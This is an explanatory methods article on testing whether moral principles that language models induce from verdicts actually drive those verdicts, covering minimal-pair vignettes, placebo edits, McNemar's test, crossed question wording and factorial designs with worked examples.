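# Counterfactual Minimal-Pair Vignettes: Testing Whether Induced Moral Principles Drive Verdicts

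## What is an induced moral principle, and how can it fit verdicts without driving them?

A minimal pair is a pair of vignettes, or short written cases, that differ in only one feature. For example, a man breaks the same promise in both versions, but a friend was counting on it in only one. Researchers put both versions to a judge, who may be a person or a language model, and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the feature affected that judge's answer. The pair is counterfactual because the edited version shows what the case would have been like if that one feature had been different.

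Such experiments have a new use because language models can now read a large set of moral verdicts and write principles that seem to explain them. A verdict is a judgment on a particular case, such as "wrong" or "permissible", or a rating of how wrong it is. An induced principle is a general statement that someone extracts from a set of verdicts to explain them, such as "breaking a promise is wrong if someone relied on it". The consideration is the feature of a case that, according to the principle, counts for or against the act. In this example, it is the fact that someone relied on the promise.

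An induced principle may match the verdicts because it names the factor that drove them, or because it names another factor that tends to accompany the real one. We often cannot tell which from the verdicts alone, partly because of how models arrive at these principles.

### How a language model extracts principles

Several later methods build on one procedure. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, worked with pairs of chatbot answers in which a person had marked the better one. The name reverses Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers first write a list of principles, the constitution, and a language model then judges answers by that list. Findeis and colleagues start from the judgments and look for the list. Little in their procedure depends on what the judgments are about, and a moral verdict can take the same form, a choice between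 "wrong" and "not wrong". There are five steps:

1. A language model looks at one pair and the person's choice, and writes several principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for every pair.
2. Many of these principles are near-duplicates. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, places them all in one space, and a clustering algorithm groups the neighbours.
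3. The program picks one principle at random from each group and discards the others.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to each pair and records whether it favours the first answer, favours the second, or is not relevant. Findeis and colleagues call these records votes.
5. The program compares the votes with the person's choices. It drops principles that do not help, along with those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs (the default setting). It ranks the survivors by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

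The researchers then test how well the finished list reconstructs the choices. They give a language model the constitution and the pairs without their labels, and count how often it chooses as the person did. They look for the constitution *c*, of at most *n* principles, that maximises agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*ₘ(*c*)), where *p*ₒ are the original choices and *p*ₘ(*c*) are the choices that model *M* makes under *c*.

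The lists capture some of the pattern in the choices they are induced from. When Findeis and colleagues built artificial data from arbitrary rules (cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon ice cream over raspberry), the procedure often returned principles close to those rules. They also reversed every label in a set of real human choices. A model with an induced constitution agreed with the reversed labels 61% of the time, compared with 34% for the same kind of model without one.

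Later work has mostly tried to improve the candidate principles. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) found that many principles fitted only the example they came from, and replaced the random pick in step 3 with the principle closest to the centre of its group. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) have model-played personas debate each choice to bring out competing rationales before principles are written.

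Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give the model the annotators' written reasons along with their choices, and one of their examples shows why. A user had written "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely asked for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one. A model guessing at the reason could easily produce a principle in favour of detail. But the annotator had written that the problem was tone, because the shorter answer asked the user to rephrase in English, which came across as dismissive.

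### Coverage, accuracy and what a good score leaves open

Coverage and accuracy describe how well a single principle fits. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the share of cases to which the principle applies, and accuracy as the share of those cases in which the option the principle favours matches the human choice. Findeis and colleagues measured the same two quantities, calling coverage "relevance". In their data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, a principle favouring overly long answers had a coverage of 97.1% and an accuracy of 57.1%. On another data set, AlpacaEval, a principle favouring numbered lists had an accuracy of 73.4% but a coverage of only 12.2%.

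Accuracy at very low coverage is almost meaningless. In one of Clifford and colleagues' runs of the original procedure, the median principle on the final list covered 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two of 520. Median accuracy was 100% on the training pairs but fell to about 60% on new pairs.

A whole list raises a further problem, since its principles can conflict and the list does not specify what to do then. Clifford and colleagues kept the principles fixed and compared ways of turning them into choices, including letting a language model judge from the list and taking a majority vote. Averaged over three data sets and six models, these two methods agreed on only 73.4% of choices, so about a quarter of the outcomes depended on something outside the principles. The model judge matched the human choice 64.5% of the time and the majority vote 60.7%, where chance is 50%. The model judge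 can decide which principle takes precedence, but it can also bring in its own preferences. Clifford and colleagues argue that when this raises the score, some of the credit belongs to the judge rather than the list.

A refined version, ICAI+, discards weak candidate principles early and rewrites mediocre ones using examples where they fail. It raised agreement between the two methods to 78.4% and brought majority voting (64.6%) close to the model judge (65.5%). This made the principles clearer, but reconstruction by the model judge improved by only one point.

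The wording of a principle also does not fully determine which answer it supports. When two different models both judged a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed 72% of the time on which answer it supported. Two runs of the same model agreed about 80% of the time.

Clifford and colleagues compared two constitutions that two models had induced from the same conversations. One favours answers that express understanding of the user's concern and attend to relationships. The other favours answers that invite the user to elaborate, and includes a principle about practical cashflow advice. Their reconstruction accuracies on fresh pairs were 65.7% and 66.0%, so fit alone cannot show which list better describes what moved the judges. Clifford and colleagues chose these runs because their scores were close, so the comparison does not show how common such close scores are between different constitutions.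 Findeis and colleagues had already acknowledged that their principles correlate with the annotators' choices and that they cannot tell whether the annotators used those principles.

### The same problem in moral verdicts

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) examines moral dilemmas whose options differ in many ways, and tries to identify which difference was responsible for the choice. In its example, a student picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would attribute the choice to Brown's small classes and never to its coming earlier in the alphabet, but a standard statistical model has no basis for treating the two differently.

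In their method, a language model writes reasons for choosing each side of many everyday dilemmas. The model then condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions, including moral integrity, social harmony, tradition adherence and privacy, and scores the options on each dimension by comparing them. Human verdicts are used only in the test, where 450 people each made 20 choices about which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. For the 153 who saw only the dilemmas, the researchers predicted each choice from that person's other choices. A predictor using only the ten named dimensions was right 8.1 percentage points more often than one using only ten random directions in the same data. The remaining participants could also correct the model's stated inferences about what they cared about, which added another 4.5 or 2.3 points, depending on how they gave the corrections.

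Random directions are an easy comparison, but the named dimensions also did at least as well as the ten directions along which the options varied most. The dimensions evidently track something in how people choose. However, the study has no dilemma in which the researchers changed only how well an action protected privacy. Actions that protect privacy might also tend to avoid open conflict, for instance, and a dimension labelled "privacy" would then predict the choices of people who only wanted to avoid conflict.

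Participants' approval of an induced principle cannot replace testing it. In a parallel study on choosing films, one group could affirm or remove the model's inferences about their taste. They clearly preferred the resulting summaries to those made without their feedback, but the feedback did not improve the predictions.

People and models can also reach the same verdict but give different grounds for it. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 items from ETHICS, a collection of short moral cases. Three people and several language models labelled each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, about as often as the human annotators agreed with each other.

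For three of the five kinds of item, annotators and models also picked the reasons for their verdicts from a fixed menu, and their choices differed. In the items about duties and excuses, annotators most often marked a bad excuse as irrelevant to the duty (37.9% of their selections), while the three commercial models most often marked the case as morally wrong (57.0%). In one item, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says he doesn't have to because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, while every model chose "morally wrong". Among the moral principles on the menu for these items, annotators chose promise-keeping most often (26.9%), and the models chose it far less often.

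Some of this gap is ordinary disagreement. The human annotators barely agreed with one another about principles in the duty items. Their average overlap was 0.265 on a scale from 0 (no shared choices) to 1 (identical choices), and the overlap between people and models was 0.235. The overall shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is harder to attribute to noise. Either way, a procedure that induced principles from the verdicts alone would receive nearly the same data from people and models, so it could not recover their different grounds. Machidon and colleagues also avoid treating the grounds as causes. A model that ticks "harm" has given a justification, which does not establish that harm produced the verdict.

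### A hundred broken promises

A principle can fit verdicts well without influencing them. In an invented set of 100 cases, someone breaks a promise in each case, and in 50 of them another person had relied on the promise. Harm followed in 40 of those 50 cases and in 10 of the other 50. The judges call the act wrong in 90% of the harmful cases and 10% of the harmless ones, and reliance itself has no effect on their verdicts.

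| Kind of case | Cases | Judged wrong | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and harm | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Reliance, no harm | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Harm, no reliance | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Neither | 40 | 4 | 10% |

Suppose a language model reads the verdicts and proposes "wrong if someone relied on it, otherwise not wrong". The principle covers all 100 cases. It gets 37 of the 50 reliance cases right (36 + 1). It also gets 37 of the other 50 right, because the judges called only 13 of those wrong (9 + 4), so its accuracy is 74%. Judges condemn 74% of the broken promises that someone relied on and 26% of those that nobody relied on, a gap of 48 points. Step 5 of the procedure above would score the principle at 74 correct votes minus 26 incorrect ones, and it would pass comfortably.

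Yet the judges say "wrong" in 90% of the harmful cases and 10% of the harmless ones, whether or not there is reliance. The whole gap comes from harm, which is 60 points more common where there is reliance (80% against 20%) and raises the rate of "wrong" by 80 points. Multiplying the two gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, a gap of 48 points.

The 48-point gap is a correlation, meaning that verdicts of "wrong" are more common where reliance is present. The causal effect of reliance is the difference between a judge's verdict on a case with reliance and the verdict the same judge would give on that case without it, with everything else unchanged. Averaged over these 100 cases, that difference is zero. Harm is a confounder here, a feature that tends to occur with the consideration being tested and also affects the verdict.

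In real life, people who rely on a promise are often harmed because they relied on it, and reliance would then affect the verdict through the harm. The induced principle is the stronger claim that reliance counts in its own right, which is false in these data.

"Wrong if it caused harm" would score 90% on the same cases, so it would rank above the reliance principle. But a constitution can include several principles, and the reliance principle would probably be one of them, so a reader would take it for something the judges care about. The gap in scores also shrinks as the two features overlap more. If harm had followed in all 50 reliance cases and in none of the others, both principles would score 90%, and no further verdicts on cases like these could separate them.

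The table separates reliance from harm because it records both. Researchers can do the same with real data for any confounder they have thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) extracted features that predict which chatbot answer people prefer. They controlled for answer length because people are known to like longer answers, but they still caution that their features may not have caused the preferences.

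A confounder that nobody has named is harder to deal with, because researchers can't hold constant a feature they haven't identified. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied 317 million human preferences over texts such as short stories, news articles and academic papers. They screened criteria proposed by language models to find any that stood in for something else, such as the time of day when a post went up. In humour, creative writing and peer review, the stated criteria accounted for only 61% to 85% of the preference that a model trained on the full texts could predict. These were not moral judgments, and the reasons for moral verdicts may be easier to put into words.

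An experimenter can also write the cases that the data set lacks, such as one with the same broken promise and the same harm but with nobody relying on the promise. The experimenter can then ask whether the verdict would change if only the feature in the principle changed, which is a narrower question than how well the principle fits the verdicts.

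## How does a minimal pair test whether a consideration drives a verdict?

Minimal pairs rely on the method of difference, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in 1843. If two situations differ in only one respect, and an effect occurs in one but not the other, that difference is the cause of the effect or an indispensable part of the cause. For example, when a man dies after a shot through the heart, people blame the shot because he was in full health a moment before and nothing else had changed.

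Mill contrasted this with the method of agreement, which means collecting many situations where the effect occurs and looking for something they share. Extracting a principle from verdicts is close to the method of agreement, since the model is given cases that people judged wrong and generates a feature they have in common. Mill thought agreement was mainly useful for suggesting what to test by difference, because a shared feature might only accompany the real cause. He also pointed out that two situations that differ in a single respect rarely occur naturally, so somebody usually has to make them, which for written cases takes only an edit.

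### Smith and Jones

*Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975) uses a pair of cases to test whether killing someone is worse in itself than letting them die. In 1973 the American Medical Association had condemned mercy killing while allowing doctors to stop extraordinary treatment of dying patients. Many people accepted that distinction because they thought killing was worse.

In the first case, Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. In the second, Jones enters the bathroom with the same motive and plan, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under, and the boy drowns without his help. Rachels judged that Jones behaved no better than Smith. He concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally.

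He thought people believe otherwise because most killings they hear about are murders, often for personal gain, while the cases of letting die they hear about mostly involve doctors acting out of compassion. People then blame the killing for a difference that comes from the motive. Motive is a confounder here, as harm was when testing for reliance in the hundred broken promises. Smith and Jones have the same motive, so it cannot explain any difference between the verdicts on them.

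The two cases are not quite as alike as Rachels wanted, because Smith arranges the scene afterwards to look like an accident and Jones has no need to. This barely weakens his argument, since he found no moral difference between the cases despite Smith's extra deceit. If readers had judged Smith more harshly, the cover-up would have been a rival explanation.

Both men also behave so badly that someone asked only whether each act was wrong would answer "yes" twice, even if killing made the act slightly worse. Rachels partly avoided this problem by asking whether either man behaved better. But his evidence is still one pair and his own verdict on it, and a result that holds for two greedy cousins may not hold for doctors and dying patients.

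### From a principle to a set of pairs

To test an induced principle, researchers need many pairs, and judges who do not know what the principle is. The procedure has six steps:

1. Turn the principle into a feature and a predicted direction. For "breaking a promise is wrong if someone relied on it", the feature is that someone was relying on the promise. The prediction is that "wrong" will be more common when the feature is present.
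2. Choose base cases (the vignettes to edit) that the model did not read when it extracted the principle.
3. Write the edit in both directions. Add reliance to base cases that lack it, and remove it from base cases that have it.
4. Show the pairs to raters who do not know which feature is under test, and ask them what differs. Discard any pair in which the target feature did not change or something else did.
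5. Collect a new verdict on each version, without letting a judge see the two side by side.
6. Make placebo edits to the same base cases, rewording them without touching any morally relevant feature. Compare how far verdicts move under the two kinds of edit.

One base case might read: "Peter promised to drive a friend to the airport, then stayed in bed. The friend was counting on the lift. A neighbour happened to be going that way, and the friend caught the flight." The edited version replaces "was counting on" with "had forgotten about". The two versions are the same length, and the friend catches the flight in both. Without the vignette's last sentence, readers might assume that the friend who was counting on the lift missed the flight, and the edit would then change harm as well as reliance.

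Step 2 guards against principles that fit the cases they came from only by chance. Suppose one of the hundred broken promises was harmless, someone had relied on it, and the judge called it wrong, as the invented judges do one time in ten. A model reading that verdict might propose reliance as the reason. An experimenter then removes reliance from the case, keeps the original verdict, and collects a new one on the edited version. The judge will say "not wrong" nine times out of ten. Reliance will then appear to matter, but the judge would say "not wrong" just as often if asked again about the unedited case. Step 5 calls for new verdicts on both versions for the same reason.

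Editing leaves traces, such as an awkward sentence or a shift in tone. Experimenters control for these by adding reliance to some vignettes and removing it from others. If they only added it, every version with reliance would also be an edited text, and a judge who disliked awkward prose would seem to care about reliance.

### Counting flips

The invented judges say "wrong" in 90% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones, and they ignore reliance. Suppose an experimenter writes 100 independent pairs that change only reliance and another 100 that change only harm.

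In a harmful case, the chance that the judge says "wrong" to the version with reliance and "not wrong" to the version without it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The opposite flip is equally likely, and the harmless cases give the same figures. The experimenter should expect about 9 flips in each direction, so the flip rate (the share of pairs in which the verdict changes) is 18% even though the feature has no effect.

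For harm, the chance of a "wrong" verdict on only the harmful version is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and on only the harmless version it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The table gives the expected counts, with half of the reliance pairs built on harmful cases.

| Feature edited | "Wrong" in both versions | Only with the feature | Only without it | In neither | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 41 | 9 | 9 | 41 | 18% |
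| Harm | 9 | 81 | 1 | 9 | 82% |

The psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced a test for paired answers like these in 1947. It uses only the pairs that flipped. If the edit has no effect, flips should go either way about equally often. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), and it exceeds 3.84 by chance only about 5% of the time. It is (9 − 9)² / 18 = 0 for reliance and (81 − 1)² / 82, or about 78, for harm.

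The formula is an approximation that works poorly with fewer than about 25 flips, but the experimenter can then calculate the coin-toss probability directly. A fair coin tossed 18 times splits 14 to 4 or more unevenly about 3% of the time, and 13 to 5 or more unevenly nearly 10% of the time. Even if reliance doesn't matter, the split will seldom be exactly 9 to 9, so a split of 11 to 7 would be no reason to think that it does.

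The effect size is a separate quantity, (*b* − *c*) divided by the number of pairs. It is 80 percentage points for harm and zero for reliance. Anyone who looked only at the flip rate would think reliance affected nearly one verdict in five.

A single flip is weak evidence for the same reason. Each reliance pair has a 9% chance of flipping in the predicted direction, so an experimenter who tries twelve has a 68% chance of getting at least one flip, and could present it as a telling example. Undecided judges make chance flips more likely. A judge who says "wrong" with probability *p* in both versions will flip in either direction with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when *p* is 0.5.

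Asking about one pair a hundred times measures only one edit in one story. A hundred pairs made from five base cases are not independent, so they violate an assumption of McNemar's test.

### How far do verdicts move when nothing relevant changes?

McNemar's test accounts for verdicts that change at random, but not for editing that pushes verdicts in one direction whatever the edit is about. Mill noticed the same problem in the method of difference, where the effect may come from the means used to make the change. He thought further experiments could usually settle the matter, and placebo edits are such experiments.

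*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured how such edits affected language models' verdicts on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One language model edited the posts, and four others decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. The judges could also decline to give a verdict.

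The surface edits removed one sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the time of day, or added an irrelevant remark, such as that the weather was unusually warm. These edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts. The table compares them with reruns of the unedited posts and with edits that retold the same events from a different point of view.

| Model | Verdict varied across three reruns, no edit | Flipped under surface edits | Flipped under a new point of view |
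|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits do little beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, which probably understates the edits' effect. The rerun column counts a post if any of three runs differed, whereas a flip is one new verdict that differs from the most common of the three. A single rerun has fewer chances to differ, so with only two possible verdicts it would disagree with the usual one between a third and two-thirds as often as the rerun column suggests. That lower rate could still explain DeepSeek V3's flips, but not GPT-4.1's.

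Some of the surface edits may not have been true placebos. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts across all the kinds of edit in the study. Both thought that every post preserved the core conflict, and 94% passed all five of their checks. The failures were minor, such as a shift in tone or a detail that did not fit. But in one example, the edit deleted a sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict.

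Changing the viewpoint flipped 24.3% of verdicts overall, and third-person retelling flipped the most (27.3%). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva meant these edits to leave the conflict unchanged, though they accept that a new viewpoint can change how much intent a reader sees in the narrator. A placebo should therefore be the same kind of edit as the one under test. If the target edit rewrites the whole vignette and changes its voice, a placebo that changes only the weather will make the ordinary instability of verdicts look like an effect of the consideration.

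The placebo edits also need to use the same base cases as the edits that test the consideration. Across all the edits to the posts, verdicts of "no one at fault" flipped 54.0% of the time and verdicts of "other party at fault" 8.9%. An experimenter who tested the consideration on close calls and the placebos on clear cases would find an effect even if the consideration had none.

The study also added lines such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to shift blame away from the narrator, but the share of verdicts against the narrator rose by 1.9 points. Experimenters who had not written down the direction they expected could have reported this rise as support for almost any principle about self-justification.

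### Pairs about other norms

Even if verdicts move more under a target edit than under a placebo, the judge may be responding to something broader than the consideration. An edit that adds cruelty also makes somebody look bad, and usually adds an unpleasant word. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) built controls for this problem in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They were looking for the parts of 14 open-weight language models (models anyone can download and inspect) that produce moral judgments, but the same controls would work for verdicts.

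One study started with prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which the model completes with a word like "justified" or "wrong". This prompt is about morality, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the answer could be responding to any of these features. Earlier studies had mostly compared moral prompts with neutral ones, which differ in all three.

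Liga and colleagues wrote 282 minimal pairs of short phrases whose two versions differ by one to three tokens (words or pieces of words). In the moral pairs, the versions differ in harm, honesty, consent or the like, as with comforting or mocking a crying child. The second group involves other kinds of norms, as with greeting or avoiding the host of a party, or inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip. The third group describes things that are good or bad without judging anybody, such as a harvest after steady rain or after a drought. The moral pairs and the pairs about other norms use the same sentence templates, and the two versions of every pair have the same number of tokens.

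Five annotators rated 242 of the pairs. They did not know that the pairs were divided into groups or what the researchers expected. For each pair, they said which version was better and whether that was a judgment of anyone's conduct. If it was, they rated from 0 to 3 how far the difference was a matter of morality, prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence.

The researchers fixed the rule for keeping a pair before collecting any ratings. At least four of the five annotators had to pick the intended better version, and at least four had to see the intended kind of standard. The median moral rating had to be 2 or more for the moral pairs and 1 or less for the others. This left 227 pairs. The other 15 failed because another standard appeared to matter about as much as the one the researchers meant to vary. Authors easily miss this kind of unintended change in their own vignettes. Among the remaining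 pairs, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral group and 0.2 for the group about other norms.

The researchers then tested every pair with and without the word "morally". They examined internal features, which are patterns in a model's activity that a second, smaller network has learned to pick out. They had labelled some features as moral because those features were more active on moral prompts than on neutral ones. Most of these were responding to the word "morally" itself. In one model, 91 such features had an average activity of 0.150 on moral prompts ending in "morally", but only 0.007 when the last word was "typically". On neutral prompts, their average activity rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the last word was "morally".

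The new pairs confirmed this. In all 14 feature sets tested, with "morally" at the end, the features responded at least 70% as strongly to sentences about harvests as to moral sentences. Smaller sets, which the researchers had selected by comparing moral pairs with pairs about other norms, responded more strongly to moral content in most cases. The feature method also captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so it may have missed some moral features.

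Attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, did not depend on the word "morally" in this way. The ten heads in each model that mattered most for moral answers mattered about as much for answers about etiquette or prudence, so they are better described as heads for evaluation in general. The ratio of their contributions to the two kinds of answers was 1.00 with "morally" and 0.90 without it.

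The study also shows how much the choice of controls can matter. In one of the models, swapping a head's output between the two versions of a pair had on average 2.25 times as much effect for moral pairs as for the original control pairs, which had neutral endings and their own answer words. The ratio was 1.03 when the controls were pairs about other norms with the same ending and answer words as the moral pairs.

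A researcher could test a principle about harm in the same way by comparing pairs that add harm with pairs that add rudeness or carelessness, and asking about each with and without the word "morally". If "wrong" became as common after added rudeness as after added harm, the judge would be reacting to bad conduct in general, and the principle would be too narrow.

### Crossing the question with the order of answers

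The form of the question can also affect the verdict. When the question is "Do you approve? Yes or no", the approving answer is both "yes" and the first option, so a judge who tends to say "yes" or to pick the first option will seem to approve. Researchers often check for this by also asking "Do you oppose? Yes or no", but the approving answer is then both "no" and the second option. Because the word and the position change together, researchers cannot tell which one influenced the judge.

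The solution is to cross the answer's wording with its position by asking every combination. Suppose a model's real approval rate for an act is 50%. Suppose also that the word "yes" adds 10 points to the chance of choosing an answer and "no" subtracts 10, while being listed first adds 5 points and being listed second subtracts 5.

| Question | Order of answers | The approving answer is | Apparent approval |
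|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | Yes, no | "Yes", first | 65% |
| Do you approve? | No, yes | "Yes", second | 55% |
| Do you oppose? | Yes, no | "No", second | 35% |
| Do you oppose? | No, yes | "No", first | 45% |

The four rows average 50%, the real rate. Approval averages 60% when the approving answer is "yes" and 40% when it is "no", so the word has a 20-point effect. The same calculation for first and second place gives a 10-point effect. The first and third questions alone would have shown a 30-point gap, with no way to tell how much came from the word and how much from the position.

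In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran crossed designs on 20 moral dilemmas with ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, for a total of 1.35 million trials. The largest apparent yes-no biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position, rather than from any shift in the models' moral views. Asking for more reasoning helped unevenly. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of position (from −0.13 to −0.02, where zero is no effect) but not the effect of the word.

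Several of the newest models had a different bias. They looked consistent when Huang reversed the question, but they favoured the affirmative verdict itself, whichever word or position went with it. In GPT-5.6-Luna this bias reached +0.42, while the ordinary check showed only −0.08. Balancing the wording and the order does not expose this bias. Huang found it by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and crossing those as well.

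A minimal pair offers some protection because both versions get the same question, so a constant pull should largely, but not completely, cancel out. Huang found that the pulls were largest where a model was nearly undecided and vanished where it was sure, as would be expected if each pull added a fixed amount to the log-odds of an answer. Suppose that without any pull a judge would say "wrong" 62% of the time with reliance and 38% without it, a gap of 24 points. A strong pull towards "no" (3 units of log-odds) would reduce those rates to 8% and 3%. The gap would shrink to 5 points even though reliance still changed the log-odds by the same amount, and an experimenter with 100 pairs could easily miss it. Using four question forms lets the experimenter check whether the effect of reliance appears in each one, which requires 800 verdicts for 100 pairs.

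Another option is to drop the fixed answers. Huang also had models say in their own words what they would do, and had models from two different families classify the replies. The two classifiers agreed that 97.5% of the 23,035 replies committed to a course of action, and they never assigned opposite verdicts to the same reply. The resulting positions also agreed well with a separate graded measure of each model's view (median correlation 0.87).

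Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had much less success with free text. They gave the models each post with no instructions, and 21% of replies to unedited posts contained no verdict. When two people sorted a sample of 100 replies into five categories of blame, they agreed on 66.1%. They agreed on 88.7% when they only had to decide whether the reply blamed the narrator. Huang's models were asked to choose between two courses of action in a short dilemma, which probably explains most of the difference. For a test of broken promises, an open question that asks directly whether the act was wrong is likely to work better than inviting general comment.

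## How do factorial vignettes test several considerations at once?

A factorial vignette is a case template whose features researchers vary in combination, usually at random, so that one set of cases tests several considerations. If a list of induced principles names ten considerations, testing each with its own minimal pairs would take ten experiments. Each experiment would also hold the other nine considerations fixed, so it could not show whether they change the effect of the one being tested.

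The American sociologist Peter Rossi and his colleagues developed this approach in the 1970s and early 1980s and called it the factorial survey. Its main difficulty is the number of possible vignettes. A study of how people judge a family's social standing might describe each family by ten levels of income, 50 occupations for the head of the household, 50 for the spouse, two races and ten family sizes, which makes 500,000 possible families. Rossi solved this by giving each respondent a small random sample of vignettes and pooling the answers of many respondents. Researchers can then estimate how much each feature moves the ratings on average, though not every way the features might combine.

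In the early 1970s, market researchers developed a similar method called conjoint analysis, in which people rate or choose between products that differ in several attributes. Political scientists later adopted it to study choices between election candidates, and they have done most of the recent statistical work on it.

### Full designs, fractions and aliasing

Here is a template with three features:

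"Ana promised to water her neighbour's tomatoes. She [forgot / decided not to bother]. The neighbour [had never expected her to do it / was counting on her]. [It rained all week and the plants survived. / The week was dry and the plants died.]"

The features are intent, reliance and harm. Each is absent or present, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 vignettes, and a full design uses all eight. Suppose that judges call Ana's conduct wrong at these rates:

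| Features present | Nobody relied on the promise | Neighbour relied on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Neither harm nor intent | 10% | 10% |
| Intent only | 30% | 30% |
| Harm only | 50% | 50% |
| Harm and intent | 90% | 90% |

Reliance makes no difference in any row. Harm adds 40 points when Ana forgot and 60 points when she decided not to bother. This 20-point difference is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one consideration depends on whether another is present.

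Every added feature at least doubles the number of vignettes, so ten features need 1,024 or more. A fractional design uses only some of them, but a feature's estimated effect can then depend on which vignettes are kept. Suppose an experimenter keeps the four vignettes in which an even number of features is present: none (10%), harm and intent (90%), harm and reliance (50%), and intent and reliance (30%). The two vignettes with reliance average 40% and the two without it average 50%, so reliance seems to make judges 10 points more lenient. With the other four vignettes, the averages are 50% with reliance and 40% without, so it seems to make them 10 points harsher.

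Both results come from the interaction between harm and intent. In the first set of four, reliance is present exactly when either harm or intent is present but not both. Comparing vignettes with and without reliance is therefore the same as comparing those that have just one of harm and intent to those that have both or neither. Statisticians call two effects aliased when a reduced design cannot separate them. An experimenter who had used only one of these sets could have wrongly reported evidence for or against the principle about reliance.

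With more features, a designer can choose a fraction in which the effect of each single feature is aliased only with interactions among three or more features, which researchers usually assume to be small. Random sampling from the full set of vignettes avoids a fixed alias. In any one sample, reliance will appear slightly more often with some features than with others, but these chance imbalances shrink as the sample grows.

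Aliasing can also occur inside what looks like a single feature. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) describes an experiment on attitudes to immigration in which a news story profiled either a Russian or a Mexican immigrant. The immigrant's face, name and country of origin all changed together. Readers associate each of these with education, language and religion, so the experiment could not show which of them mattered. Another survey changed a single word, asking about "low-skilled" or "high-skilled" immigrants. Its result can clearly be attributed to that word, but this design tests only one attribute at a time, and people may answer differently when they have several to weigh.

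### The average marginal component effect

Harm in the tomato example has two effects, 40 points and 60 points, and a researcher will often want one number. Hainmueller and colleagues proposed the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which is the average change in verdicts when one feature changes, taken over the design's combinations of the other features. For vignettes that judges see one at a time, the formula is

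AMCE = Σₜ [ E *Y*(1, *t*) − E *Y*(0, *t*) ] × *p*(*t*)

Here *t* is one combination of the other features, and *p*(*t*) is the share of vignettes with that combination. *Y*(1, *t*) is the verdict a judge would give with the feature present, *Y*(0, *t*) is the verdict with it absent, and E is the average over judges. The formula averages the feature's effect across combinations, weighting each combination by *p*(*t*).

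If every combination is equally common, the AMCE of harm is the average of 40 and 60, or 50 points. Intent adds 20 points without harm and 40 with it, so its AMCE is 30. The AMCE of reliance is zero. Hainmueller and colleagues also measure interaction as the difference between a feature's AMCEs at two levels of another feature. For harm and intent, this is 60 − 40 = 20 points.

Researchers can estimate these quantities without showing any judge the same case both with and without harm. When the design assigns a feature independently of the others, its AMCE is the average verdict with the feature minus the average without it. Judges say "wrong" to 70% of the vignettes with harm and 20% of those without it, so the AMCE of harm is 50 points. In the hundred broken promises, the same subtraction gave a misleading 48 points for reliance because harm tended to accompany it. Random assignment removes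 that link, so the difference is now the effect of reliance itself, which is zero.

Hainmueller and colleagues state three assumptions:

1. A judge's answer depends only on the task at hand, and would be the same whatever the judge saw earlier and however late the task came in the survey.
2. When a task shows two profiles together, their order on the page makes no difference.
3. The features are random, and every combination to which the conclusions apply has some chance of appearing.

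Random assignment guarantees the third assumption, and researchers can partly check the others from the data. The method needs no theory of how people weigh the features, because it gives a valid average whether judges add up considerations, follow one overriding rule or stop at the first serious fault.

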